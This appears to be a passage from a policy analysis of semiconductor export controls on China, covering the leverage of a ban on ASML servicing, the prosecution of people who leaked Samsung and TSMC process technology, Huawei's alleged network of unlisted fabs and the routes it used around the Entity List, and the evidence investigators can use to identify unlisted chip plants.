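The plant would lose over a quarter of its working chips without any machine failing permanently. This estimate depends entirely on the assumed figures, so the actual loss could be much smaller or larger.

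#### The case that China would cope

Critics expect Chinese companies to take over the work. Lithos Graphein, a pseudonymous lithography veteran cited by the Hindustan Times, argues that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, which could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and mine their data. Many of the people who know most about ASML's machines in China live there, so a ban on the company would not remove them.

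Chinese plants have already bought second-hand stages, optical parts, sensors and control systems, some of them from machines dismantled abroad, according to Tom's Hardware, citing the *Financial Times*. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, install and calibrate the parts. According to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the leading Huawei-backed lithography machine uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML. The lenses presumably came from ASML machines or ASML's supply of spares.

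This evidence partly supports both sides. It shows that Chinese engineers take ASML machines apart and reuse what they find, even while ASML provides maintenance, but that they still need ASML's parts. They could dismantle some machines to repair others for years, but this would use up a stock that China could no longer replenish.

If China has 343 immersion machines and loses 10% of the remaining machines each year, it will still have about 200 after five years. If the Chinese government prioritized AI, it could move the best machines and engineers from 28 nm and memory plants to its 7 nm lines and use the other machines for parts. A nationwide servicing ban might therefore affect carmakers before AI companies.

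A ban limited to advanced plants would avoid some of that harm but would be easier to evade, because a chipmaker could still get ASML engineers and spare parts at its 28 nm plant, which might be across the street from its advanced one. The difference in scope also explains why ASML has described the cost so differently. *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said a limit on servicing some high-end machines would affect only a few Chinese plants and would not significantly change the company's outlook. ASML now warns of a much larger loss, but that warning assumes a full ban.

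#### How long the lever lasts

Servicing gives the allies leverage only until Chinese companies can service the machines themselves or replace them. Reuters reported that a successful scanner from Aishengna would give Chinese chipmakers an alternative if foreign servicing stopped. The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. A servicing ban in 2027 would probably have more effect than the same ban in 2030.

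A full ban would most likely reduce output gradually, with the worst effects on the finest chip layers. It would probably slow China's growth in AI chips more than it reduced existing production, at least for the first year or two. Output might fall much faster if ASML's spare parts prove hard to copy, and only ASML has the repair records that would show how often its machines need them.

### Licences for sharing technology with foreign nationals

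U.S. law also treats the release of controlled technical data to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. A toolmaker may therefore need a licence to let a Chinese engineer work with controlled designs, as it would to send the designs to China. American citizens and green card holders are exempt.

When BIS tightened its rules in October 2022, employers needed a licence for certain newly controlled chip and computer technology only if they showed a foreign national more than that person could already see. This meant companies did not have to remove existing staff from projects overnight, and hiding information those staff already knew would have achieved little.

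Deemed-export rules work best for files, because a company can limit who opens them. They do not prevent an engineer from learning on the job and using general skills elsewhere. They also have no effect on a country's own citizen who leaves with its most valuable secrets, which is the problem South Korea and Taiwan have faced.

### South Korean and Taiwanese law

Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC have the process knowledge that Chinese chipmakers most want, so South Korea and Taiwan rely heavily on criminal law to protect it. South Korea keeps a list of "national core technologies", which includes advanced memory processes. Companies need government approval to export listed technologies developed with state funding, and must report exports of the others. Anyone who leaks a listed technology for use abroad faces at least three years in prison, and since July 2025 the maximum fine has been 6.5 billion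 won.

In 2022, Taiwan amended its National Security Act so that stealing "national core key technologies" for foreign use carries five to twelve years in prison. These technologies include processes for making chips at 14 nm and below. People who work on them with substantial government funding need permission to travel to China. Taiwan also prosecutes Chinese companies that recruit engineers through unapproved offices or pose as local or foreign businesses.

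#### A copied Samsung plant

In June 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former Samsung executive, who had also been a vice-president at SK Hynix, with stealing the information needed to copy a Samsung memory plant. They alleged that in 2018 and 2019 he used Samsung's floor plans, process layout and cleanroom designs to plan a plant in Xi'an, China, close to Samsung's own. They also charged six other people and put Samsung's loss at no less than 300 billion won (about $233 million). He denied the charges.

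The plant was never built because a Taiwanese investor did not provide the 8 trillion won it had promised. In September 2024 South Korean police arrested the executive again, this time over the alleged use of Samsung's 20 nm DRAM process at a company in Chengdu. The police valued that technology at 4.3 trillion won. Sums like these usually reflect development costs or expected losses, so they do not measure how much the Chinese company gained.

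#### Memory processes at CXMT

In February 2025 a Seoul trial court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison and fined him 200 million won for passing 18 nm DRAM process information to CXMT. Either side could appeal the ruling.

In December 2025, prosecutors charged ten more people, including former Samsung staff, over an alleged leak of technology for a later generation of DRAM. They alleged that one researcher had copied hundreds of process steps by hand before moving to CXMT. Monitoring company computers would not detect that kind of copying. The alleged leak would also have been unusually valuable because CXMT hired people who could adapt the recipes.

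#### TSMC's 2 nm process

In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people over trade secrets from TSMC's 2 nm process, its most advanced at the time. They alleged that a former TSMC engineer who had joined Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary obtained information from former colleagues to help his new employer win orders for etching machines. The prosecutors sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years. In December 2025 they charged the subsidiary too, seeking a fine of NT$120 million.

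The alleged recipient was therefore a toolmaker in an allied country, not a Chinese chipmaker. The charges did not allege Chinese espionage, though people often cite the case as evidence of it. The case does show why toolmakers are an unusual risk to their customers. They need to understand a process to supply machines for it, and they sell similar machines to competitors.

These cases show that the law can punish leaks, but usually years after the information has gone. A prison sentence in Seoul does not stop CXMT from using a process it has already learned. Long sentences may deter other engineers, but court cases are weak evidence of this because they cover only people who were caught.

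### Former ASML engineers and the EUV prototype

China's reported EUV prototype is the most ambitious known attempt to combine recruited experts with second-hand parts. In *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, Jacobs relays a Reuters account in which people familiar with the project said that a team in Shenzhen, including several former ASML engineers, completed the machine in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor. Huawei coordinates the work, which is part of a six-year national programme.

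The team took parts from older ASML machines and bought others from used ASML, Nikon and Canon equipment, some of it at online auctions. Recruits from abroad could receive signing bonuses of 3–5 million yuan (roughly $420,000–700,000). Dir.bg's *Бивши инженери на ASML тайно са изградили в Китай прототип на EUV-литограф*, a Bulgarian account of the same project, reports that some recruits used false papers and worked under constant video surveillance. It adds that European rules limit how far ASML can track its former engineers.

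The machine reportedly generates EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government's target for a working chip was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. To make chips, the machine must also carry the light through a chain of near-perfect mirrors, align each layer to within a few nanometres and keep doing so for months. A Chinese start-up has separately shown an EUV source with 15 watts of output, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines use sources of several hundred watts, and a weaker source makes a machine slower.

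Observers disagree about how much the prototype matters. In *The myth of China's stolen EUV machine meets reality*, Jacobs relays a sceptical analysis that calls it a nonfunctional patchwork of scavenged parts. That seems too dismissive if the machine does produce EUV light, but in both accounts it had made no chips. In October 2026 China was again promoting an EUV breakthrough, while Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, stressed how far behind it still was. UBS does not expect China to match ASML's best machine this decade.

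In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected a complete EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and as of late July nobody had published evidence for the claim. Gilli and colleagues argue that even a complete machine would mainly speed up engineers' work on individual parts, since its owner would still lack experience in making them work together. China would also need suitable photoresists, mask blanks and inspection tools, which a handful of mostly Japanese companies supply.

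Their argument is convincing for the next few years but weaker over a decade. ASML's engineers also learned by trial and error, and the Shenzhen team can do the same with better guidance, because former ASML employees can tell it which approaches failed. That is often the most expensive thing to find out. Recruitment has probably saved China years of work on EUV, even though it has not produced a usable machine.

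### What the restrictions cost

These restrictions burden engineers most directly. An American who worked at an advanced Chinese plant in October 2022 had to obtain a licence, leave the job or give up U.S. citizenship. The limit on South Korean and Taiwanese engineers is less clear. They may change employers but may not take secrets with them, and secrets are hard to separate from the general skill gained over years of work. A ban on joining foreign competitors would be clearer, but it would weaken engineers' bargaining power at home and make the profession less attractive.

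Deemed-export rules deliberately discriminate by nationality. Two Chinese-born engineers may do the same work and have the same family ties, yet only the one without a green card needs a licence. Khan notes that such controls can prevent foreign nationals from working in parts of American industry. Jacobs reports that the Netherlands now requires its universities and research institutions to screen foreign staff for work on sensitive technologies.

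Screening foreigners would also have stopped few of the leaks in the best-documented cases. The people accused or convicted of leaking Samsung's memory processes were mainly South Koreans, and the alleged leak at TSMC involved former and current employees in Taiwan. Limits based on a person's role, such as restricting who may see a complete process, would have been more relevant.

Hiring restrictions can also send talent to Chinese toolmakers. A Chinese engineer whom an American toolmaker turns away may join Naura or SiCarrier instead, and one who leaves an American toolmaker after several years takes that experience along. The House Select Committee on the CCP wants the United States and its allies to attract the world's best engineers, and broad limits on foreign staff would undermine that aim.

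Gilli and colleagues recommend retention and counter-recruitment, which could mean better pay for the few hundred people with the most sensitive knowledge. Companies could also pay departing specialists to stay out of the industry for a year or two while their knowledge goes out of date. The payments would be large per person but small compared with the value prosecutors attach to a single memory process, and companies could make them without treating every foreign engineer as a suspect.

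## How unlisted plants obtain tools through intermediaries

The unlisted plants that most worry US officials ordered their machines from the big toolmakers, which could often deliver without a licence. The intermediary was usually a Chinese company that worked for or alongside a company on the Entity List but was not yet listed itself. Most of these sales appear to have been legal at the time.

### Huawei's network of plants

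Huawei relied on other companies to make the chips it designed, so it needed new suppliers when the United States cut it off from TSMC in 2020. SMIC took on part of the work. Huawei also invested in other Chinese chip companies, more than 60 since 2019 according to the House Select Committee on the CCP.

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group of American chip companies, warned that Huawei was also secretly acquiring chip plants. According to *Huawei accused of using affiliates to skirt US chip sanctions*, on the trade site Telecoms.com, the association said Huawei had received $30 billion for chipmaking from the Chinese government and Shenzhen, its home city. Huawei had reportedly bought two plants and was building a third, all through affiliates. An affiliate could import equipment that Huawei could not if suppliers did not know Huawei was behind it.

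BIS neither confirmed nor denied that the network exists. It told Fox Business it was "no surprise" that Huawei, the Shenzhen chipmaker PXW and other restricted companies had sought state support, and that it kept its controls under review (*Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*). Huawei did not immediately respond to Fox Business.

According to Chinese company records, PXW, SwaySure, PST and the toolmaker SiCarrier all belong to the same subsidiary of Shenzhen's state-asset agency. The agency also has a large stake, perhaps just under half, in the phone brand Honor. Huawei sold Honor in 2020 to free it from the restrictions on Huawei, so Shenzhen had already helped separate one business from a listed company.

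The alleged network also includes SiEn, a chipmaker in the northern city of Qingdao, but the committee does not count it among the Shenzhen agency's companies. The committee says Huawei is inextricably linked to the operations of SiEn, SwaySure and PST, and that Huawei once had at least serious discussions about investing directly in SiEn.

Shared ownership does not prove that Huawei runs these plants. Chinese governments own much of the country's chip industry, and Shenzhen would have reasons to fund chip plants even if Huawei were based elsewhere. The committee says Huawei directs plants that look independent, but the public evidence it cites is thin: reports in the *Financial Times* and Bloomberg, and two pages from user-written forums run by the search company Baidu. American officials may have better evidence they have not published.

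The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024) gives the legal test for listing a company, which is reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that the company is acting against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. The bureau therefore did not need to prove that Huawei was in control. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, add companies by majority vote.

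BIS listed PXW first, in December 2022, two months after Bloomberg reported that it might help Huawei get around American sanctions. The others in the group stayed off the list for two more years. On 16 October 2024 the committee's leaders wrote to the commerce secretary and named SwaySure, PST and SiEn as apparent members of Huawei's network. BIS listed all three on 2 December, along with SiCarrier and six other companies, because they might help Huawei make advanced chips in China.

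BIS presumes it will deny a license for anything an American company wants to send to SiEn. For PST and SwaySure, it presumes denial for advanced and node-agnostic tools but reviews less sensitive items case by case. All three plants, but not SiCarrier, have the footnote 5 designation, which extends US controls to certain foreign-made machines.

The listings also affect machines the plants already own. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that a software key that renews the right to use a machine can need its own licence. If BIS lists a plant that has already bought a machine, the supplier may need a licence to send the next key.

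#### How much the network bought

Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in the SemiAnalysis article *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, up 27% from 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022. By their estimate, the network had become the world's fourth-largest buyer of chipmaking tools, and more than half of its machines came from American companies.

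They published the estimate in October 2024, so part of it was a forecast. It also depends on which companies belong to the network, and they describe their chart of it as incomplete. But the estimate is plausible in size. According to the committee's figures, Lam sold about $3.3 billion of equipment in its 2024 fiscal year to Chinese companies that the United States had not yet restricted but would by February 2025. That group is wider than Huawei's network, but Lam is only one of three big American suppliers.

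If tools make up 70–80% of the cost of an advanced plant, $7.3 billion would equip one costing roughly $9–10 billion. The plants may also have wanted the foreign machines to help their sister company SiCarrier improve its own tools. Patel and colleagues say that Chinese fabs often place a domestic tool beside a foreign one and run the same experiments on both, so that engineers can use the foreign tool's results to improve the domestic one.

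Both SemiAnalysis and the committee want tighter controls. Patel and colleagues would update the Entity List every month and extend American jurisdiction to tools with any American content. These policy views are a reason to treat both sources' statements about motives with care, but company records and sales figures don't depend on those views.

### Six routes around the rules

The companies in Huawei's network and their neighbours have had several ways to get equipment that a listed plant could not buy. Some require only an unlisted buyer, while others require someone to lie or move a machine without permission.

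| Route | Rule it gets around | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A new company with no formal ties to a listed one | Entity List | Closed to American suppliers for the companies listed in 2024, open to new ones |
| An unlisted plant beside a listed one | Entity List and end-use control | Open if the buildings are not connected |
| Two buildings joined by a wafer bridge | End-use control | Closed on paper since December 2024 |
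| A plant declared at an older node | End-use control | Open unless the exporter has reason to doubt the buyer |
| Delivery to one site, then transfer to another | End-use control and Entity List | Already illegal without a licence, but hard to police |
| Sale from a toolmaker's factory abroad | Limits of U.S. jurisdiction | Partly closed since December 2024 |

#### New companies

A listing applies to a legal entity, and a city government can create a new entity at little cost. Patel and colleagues argue that China can set up such companies faster than BIS can list them. The committee adds that Chinese companies can cooperate without formal corporate links. Even the suspended Affiliates Rule would not cover a company that no listed party owns.

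But a new company needs a plant to make chips, and a plant takes much longer to build than a company takes to register. Even when construction takes only 20 months, BIS has time to act before most of the tools arrive. It did not act in time with PST and SwaySure, so the delay in those cases reflects how slowly BIS lists companies as much as how quickly China can create them.

#### Neighbouring plants

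Patel and colleagues used satellite images to find unlisted plants next to listed ones. Pengjin High-Tech, which says it will make chips from gallium nitride, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. A company called Pensun has a new plant in Shenzhen next to one of SMIC's. Pengjin and Pensun were not on the Entity List at the time, so they could import nearly all the equipment used for 7 nm chips, except the few tools under country-wide control.

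Location alone is weak evidence of evasion. Chip plants often cluster in industrial parks because they need the same supplies of very pure water, gases and electricity. Pengjin's orders would be stronger evidence. Gallium nitride is mainly useful for power and radio chips, and most plants that work with it use wafers smaller than 300 mm. If Pengjin ordered large numbers of 300 mm etching tools suited to advanced silicon chips, the supplier would have good reason to ask who would use them.

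#### SMIC's wafer bridge

SMIC has two plants connected by an enclosed bridge with an automated overhead track. According to Patel and colleagues, one plant was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic chips. The other ran older processes and could import node-agnostic tools.

The bridge between the two buildings would let SMIC use the older building's tools for advanced chips without moving them. A wafer could start in the advanced building, travel along the track to the older one for an etching step, and return for the next exposure. An inspector would still find the etching machine at the address on the order, where the supplier delivered it.

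Patel and colleagues treat it as obvious that SMIC used the bridge this way, but they present no evidence that an advanced wafer crossed it. A company could also build such a bridge to share capacity between two older production lines. Still, BIS had a strong case for changing the rule, because no exporter could see from outside what the track was carrying.

In December 2024, BIS added a red flag that only an advisory opinion can clear for buildings that are physically connected, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS Further Targets China's Ability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). The red flag took effect immediately, while companies had until the end of the month to comply with most of the other changes. The red flag does not apply to Pengjin and PXW if only a street lies between them.

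#### Declared nodes

A chipmaker may also get equipment for a plant by stating an older node than the one the plant is working on. Hua Hong's Fab 6 in Shanghai shows how hard it is to judge such a statement. The website of its affiliate Huali describes the plant as 28/22 nm. But Newsmax's *US Halts Chip Tool Shipments to China's Hua Hong* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says research on 7 nm chips began there in 2025 with support from SiCarrier. Huali planned to start with capacity for a few thousand 7 nm wafers a month, and Huawei planned to move some of its AI chip production there from SMIC.

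The website may have been accurate, since a plant can sell 28 nm chips while a small team develops a 7 nm process in the same building, and companies rarely advertise processes they can't yet sell. An exporter that relied on the website would still have had outdated information about the plant. Hua Hong did not immediately respond to Reuters. In April 2026 the Commerce Department ordered several suppliers to stop certain shipments to Fab 6 and to a second site, Fab 8a, which did not appear on the company's website and was thought to be under construction.

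The memory maker CXMT escaped the controls for a time because the rules changed. Patel and colleagues say the original October 2022 rules covered its DRAM process. In 2023 BIS changed how it measured the spacing of features on a DRAM chip, which put CXMT's unchanged process just outside the threshold. CXMT also began calling the process 19 nm, after earlier calling it 17 nm and 18.5 nm. Patel and colleagues suggest that lobbying by toolmakers may have influenced the rule change, since Applied Materials had earned over $3 billion from CXMT, but they offer no direct evidence.

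In December 2024, BIS based the DRAM threshold on measurable features of the chip, which has made renaming a DRAM process less useful. But the threshold for logic chips still refers to a node.

#### Transfers after delivery

Patel and colleagues say that a buyer can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it to any plant. Moving a machine under U.S. jurisdiction to an advanced plant without a licence is illegal, but BIS has difficulty policing such moves inside China.

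In December 2024, BIS listed SMIC's research company in Shanghai and the Northern Integrated Circuit Technology Innovation Center in Beijing because of this risk. BIS said both had acquired or tried to acquire American tools or components that might support advanced production at listed companies' plants. A research centre is a convenient buyer because it has a legitimate reason to order one of each kind of tool, though it would find it much harder to justify an order for 20 identical etching machines.

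BIS did not publish evidence that any of these tools reached a production line. Moving a tool is also difficult, because workers have to disconnect the gas, vacuum and power lines, transport several tonnes of delicate equipment and set it up again. The new owner may then need the maker's help to calibrate it, which would give the maker a chance to notice the new address if its engineers still visit.

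#### Factories outside the United States

Before December 2024, American toolmakers could legally use factories abroad to supply some plants that they could not supply from the United States. Patel and colleagues describe an etching chamber that Lam could not export from the United States to an advanced Chinese plant. Lam could build the same chamber in Malaysia and sell it to that plant, even if the plant was on the Entity List, as long as no American took part in making, selling, installing or servicing it. Applied Materials and KLA could do the same from Singapore.

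The trade through intermediaries is large. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmakers made record profit in 2025, despite slipping margins* reports that direct shipments of American tools to China fell 34% in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. China imported $5.7 billion of chipmaking equipment from Singapore, up more than 17%, and $3.4 billion from Malaysia, more than twice as much as in 2024. The three American toolmakers still earned a combined $19 billion in China over their 2025 fiscal years.

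These figures show that direct American exports are a poor guide to American companies' sales, but they do not measure evasion. Most Chinese plants make older chips and can legally buy these machines. Companies also build factories in Malaysia and Singapore to lower costs and be closer to customers in Asia, and some of the equipment came from other manufacturers.

The December 2024 rules on foreign-made machines closed part of this route, but node-agnostic machines that American companies build abroad can still go to many Chinese plants, including listed ones without the footnote 5 mark. This is probably why McGuire, who welcomed the April 2026 order on Hua Hong, said it would have an effect only if it covered shipments from the toolmakers' overseas subsidiaries. A machine under U.S. jurisdiction still needs a licence when it is sent through another country, which was the issue when American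 authorities investigated Applied Materials over shipments to SMIC through South Korea.

### Did new buyers replace the restricted ones?

If listings only push orders from one Chinese company to another, they cause paperwork and delay but do little to limit AI chips. Lam's sales are the best public evidence on whether this happened. The committee compared its 2023 and 2024 fiscal years in two ways:

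- Sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted at the time of the sale fell by about $900 million.
- Sales to all Chinese companies that were restricted by February 2025, whenever that happened, rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion.

The $3.7 billion includes what was left of the sales to companies that were already restricted. Sales to companies restricted only later must therefore have made up for the $900 million fall as well as producing the $2 billion rise:

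increase in sales to later-restricted companies = $2.0 billion + $0.9 billion = $2.9 billion

The committee thinks Lam may have redirected sales to substitutes that were "stepping in to fill the same role" as the restricted companies. It points out that the two changes in share of Lam's Chinese revenue, a fall of 22 percentage points and a rise of 20, are nearly the same size. But this similarity means little, because the 20-point rise already has the fall subtracted from it.

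The $900 million decrease was also less than a third of the $2.9 billion increase. Even if every lost order had gone to a new company, most of the growth must have come from plants adding new capacity, although some of that capacity may have been meant for Huawei.

#### Evidence for substitution

Tokyo Electron sells many of the same kinds of tool as Lam, but it could supply most listed Chinese companies without an American licence, so its customers had much less reason to order through an intermediary. If the growth had come only from a building boom at certain plants, both toolmakers should have seen a similar shift.

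| Share of Chinese revenue from companies restricted only later | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lam | about 10% | about 52% | +42 points |
| Tokyo Electron | about 23% | about 30% | +7 points |

Lam's share rose about six times as much as Tokyo Electron's and ended well above it. This suggests that American restrictions affected which Chinese companies bought from Lam. The comparison is not exact, because the companies' fiscal years differ and their products only partly overlap.

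Sales to the Shenzhen plants follow a similar pattern. PXW, which BIS had listed in December 2022, was among the top 30 Chinese customers of ASML and Tokyo Electron but of none of the American toolmakers. Its unlisted sister companies, SwaySure and PST, were top customers of all five toolmakers. The same city fund could therefore still buy many American machines through the unlisted companies.

#### Other explanations

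The companies restricted by February 2025 include CXMT, which the committee counts as restricted because the Pentagon put it on its list of Chinese military companies in January 2025. That list does not require a licence for tool sales, and CXMT is an established memory maker with its own reasons to expand. Four of the five toolmakers sold to CXMT. If Lam was one of them, some of its growth was unrelated to replacing a restricted buyer.

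Some of the orders may also have been too old to be a response to the restrictions. Several toolmakers told the committee that they had spare capacity in 2023 because customers outside China cut their spending, and that they used it to ship Chinese orders that had been waiting since 2021 and 2022. A company that ordered a machine in 2021 was not buying it in place of a company that BIS listed at the end of 2022. Lam's figures fit this account, because its worldwide revenue fell between 2023 and 2024 while its revenue from China grew.

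Douglas Bettinger, Lam's chief financial officer, told investors that restrictions had removed perhaps the company's largest customer, a Chinese maker of NAND flash memory. He said that the growth from 2023 to 2024 came from "a different mix entirely", with almost no Chinese NAND. The new buyers were therefore not taking over that customer's production, though they may have served the same national programme in other ways, such as by making logic chips for Huawei.

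Some substitution probably occurred at Lam, and the comparison with Tokyo Electron is the best evidence for it. The amount is unknown, but the order dates would help estimate it, because only orders placed after the listings could have been a response to them.

None of this means Lam broke the law. Each of the five toolmakers told the committee that it complied with export controls or had adequate procedures for doing so. Lam's 2024 fiscal year ended in June, five months before BIS listed SwaySure, PST and SiEn. A toolmaker could have sold without a licence to a customer it knew was close to Huawei, as long as it had good reason to believe that the plant made only older chips.

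### The Soviet precedent

The Soviet Union also used intermediaries to buy chipmaking equipment. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. A CIA paper from April 1982, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, reported that Soviet buyers had illegally acquired hundreds of pieces of Western microelectronics equipment over more than ten years for plants that served the military.

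In the late 1970s, the West German dealer Werner Bruchhausen bought equipment from American manufacturers through a group of companies in Southern California. The companies told the manufacturers that the equipment would stay in the United States, then shipped it to West Germany, and Bruchhausen sold it to the Soviet bloc. A Chinese plant that lies about its node deceives its supplier in much the same way.

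CoCom's controls differed mainly in covering the whole Soviet bloc. Soviet buyers had to smuggle in each restricted machine and could not easily ask the manufacturer to install or repair it. Huawei's network could order openly from inside China, and the toolmakers' engineers could come to set up the machines. The bloc-wide controls did not stop Soviet purchases, but they made them slower and riskier than buying through a company that BIS had not yet listed.

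## Finding an unlisted plant and judging what it makes

BIS listed PXW two years before its sister plants SwaySure and PST, and part of that delay went on gathering evidence. An investigator who suspects a plant has to answer four questions:

- Is there a plant?
- Who controls it?
- Which node does it run?
- How much does it produce?

Evidence that answers one of these questions may not help answer another. A satellite image can prove that a factory exists, but the roof looks the same whether the factory makes 28 nm or 7 nm chips. A laboratory can identify a phone processor's node by cutting the chip open, but it usually can't tell which plant made the chip.

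| Evidence | What it can establish | What it misses | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, size, links between buildings | Owner and node | Within months of groundbreaking |
| Power and gas supply | Whether a plant is running, and its rough size | Node; other industries use similar amounts | Partly during construction, mostly at start-up |
| Company registers | Formal owners and managers | Control without ownership | Soon after registration |
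| Tenders and job advertisements | Planned equipment, processes and customers | Anything the company leaves out | Months before production |
| Customs data | Type and value of imported machines | Which plant received them | A month or two after import |
| Toolmakers' order and service records | Models, numbers and sites of machines | Domestic and second-hand machines | Before delivery, for orders |
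| Informants | Plans, customers, node and yield | Whatever the informant doesn't know or gets wrong | At any time |
| Teardowns of finished chips | Node, and usually the manufacturer | Site, output, and chips that never go on sale | After the chips reach the market |

### Finding the building

A fab is easier to recognise from above than most factories because it has a large electricity supply, chemical stores, water treatment and a lot of equipment for cleaning and cooling air. It also uses so much nitrogen that it usually has a gas plant on or near the site. But a display panel factory needs much the same things, so images alone may not show which one a company is building.

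In May 2025, the *Financial Times* used satellite images and other evidence to report on three plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. It compared images from 2022 and April 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production*. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports that the images came from Planet Labs and showed a huge complex under construction since 2022. The images could not show who was behind the complex. Two of the three plants reportedly belonged to SiCarrier and SwaySure. The newspaper linked all three to Huawei through people familiar with the matter and visits to the area, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China*.

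Researchers who study how to verify AI treaties are optimistic about this first step. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could set up satellite monitoring for new fabs and data centres in under a year. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, also see no technological hurdle to monitoring fab construction. Both papers describe their assessments as preliminary. Scher and Thiergart also assume political will comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, a level of support that export controls have never had.

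Electricity use can show that a plant has started running. A fab works around the clock, so its demand barely changes between day and night. But Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the same is true of smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and data centres, so a steady load does not identify a fab. An outside government also has trouble getting the figures. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest obtaining grid data through espionage or using devices that measure grid activity. They add that a country could hide a data centre's consumption by putting it inside a power plant. A chipmaker could hide a fab's consumption more simply by building it next to another fab.

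### Identifying the owner and the customers

The House Select Committee on the CCP used company registers to trace a link from PXW to the Shenzhen agency that owned its sister plants. But registers record only formal ownership, and a company can also control a plant through contracts or by being its only customer. Companies sometimes reveal more in documents they write for investors and job seekers.

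Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk, studied the prospectus of MaxOne Semiconductor, a Chinese company that makes probe cards, which test chips before packaging. For three years in a row, more than a third of MaxOne's sales had gone to a customer it called only "Company B". In an old job advertisement, MaxOne had written that Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, had adopted its products, and in another it had described a long-term relationship with Huawei. Kharon concluded that Company B was probably HiSilicon. Neither MaxOne nor Huawei responded to its questions.

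Kharon found six component makers and chip designers that took investment from Huawei, built closer ties with it, and then sought stock market listings with prospectuses that hid the name of their largest customer. None of the six is a suspected advanced-node plant, but an investigator could use the same records to study one. Job advertisements, for example, could be evidence, because a plant that says it makes 28 nm chips has little reason to seek engineers experienced in quadruple patterning.

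This kind of evidence is disappearing. In 2017 the chip designer Triductor advertised for a team that worked on HiSilicon's chips. By 2021 its advertisements mentioned only "a leading domestic IC design company", and it has since removed some references to Huawei from the internet. Investigators therefore need to save such pages when they appear, before anyone has a reason to suspect the company.

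Informants can reveal a plant years before any document does. In 2020, engineers and executives told reporters about a planned chip plant for Huawei (Los Angeles Times, 2020). The plant was to start with 45 nm chips, move to 28 nm by the end of 2021 and reach 20 nm by late 2022. The report came out well before the Guanlan images, but it described what Huawei hoped to do, so an official could not have used it to show what any plant was making in 2022.

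Wasil and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission does, by giving them 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information. Three people who reported misconduct at the bank Merrill Lynch received $83 million. An engineer inside a Chinese plant would risk a long prison sentence by contacting a foreign government. Payments would probably work better for employees of toolmakers and parts suppliers outside China, who can report a suspicious order at much less risk.

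### Tracing the machines

Customs data can reveal a national surge in purchases. Wasil and colleagues would look for imports that far exceed what a region's declared facilities need. Suppose China's known plants had room for 60 new immersion scanners in a year and the country imported 90. The extra 30 might be in an unknown plant or in a stockpile, and customs data would not show which.

Toolmakers know much more, because their order records give each machine's model, configuration, delivery date and address, and their service engineers can see whether it is still there and what is next to it. These records come closest to being a single source for all four questions, but they leave out Chinese-made tools and machines bought second-hand. The companies that hold them also have little incentive to report a problem.

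Even a complete list of the types of tool in a plant may not reveal its node. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* cites industry sources who say that chipmakers can sometimes use more than 90% of their equipment both for nodes at 14 nm and above and for nodes at 10 nm and below. The number of each tool reveals more than the types do, because multiple patterning sends every wafer through the scanners more often.

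### What finished chips reveal

A teardown gives the firmest evidence of a chip's node because it relies on physical measurements, not on the company's name for its process. A laboratory removes the chip from its package, slices through it and photographs the layers under an electron microscope. It then measures features such as the spacing of the fins and wires and the size of the memory cells.

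Public evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips came from a teardown about a year after the chips began shipping. In 2022 the research firm TechInsights took apart a processor from a Bitcoin-mining machine. *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* concluded that SMIC appeared to have made the processor with 7 nm technology. It had been shipping since July 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*.

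People in the industry were less surprised than the public. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, says they fully expected the finding because they had long known about tape-outs (customers handing finished designs to the foundry) for the process. An official with good industry contacts could have known about SMIC's progress well before TechInsights confirmed it.

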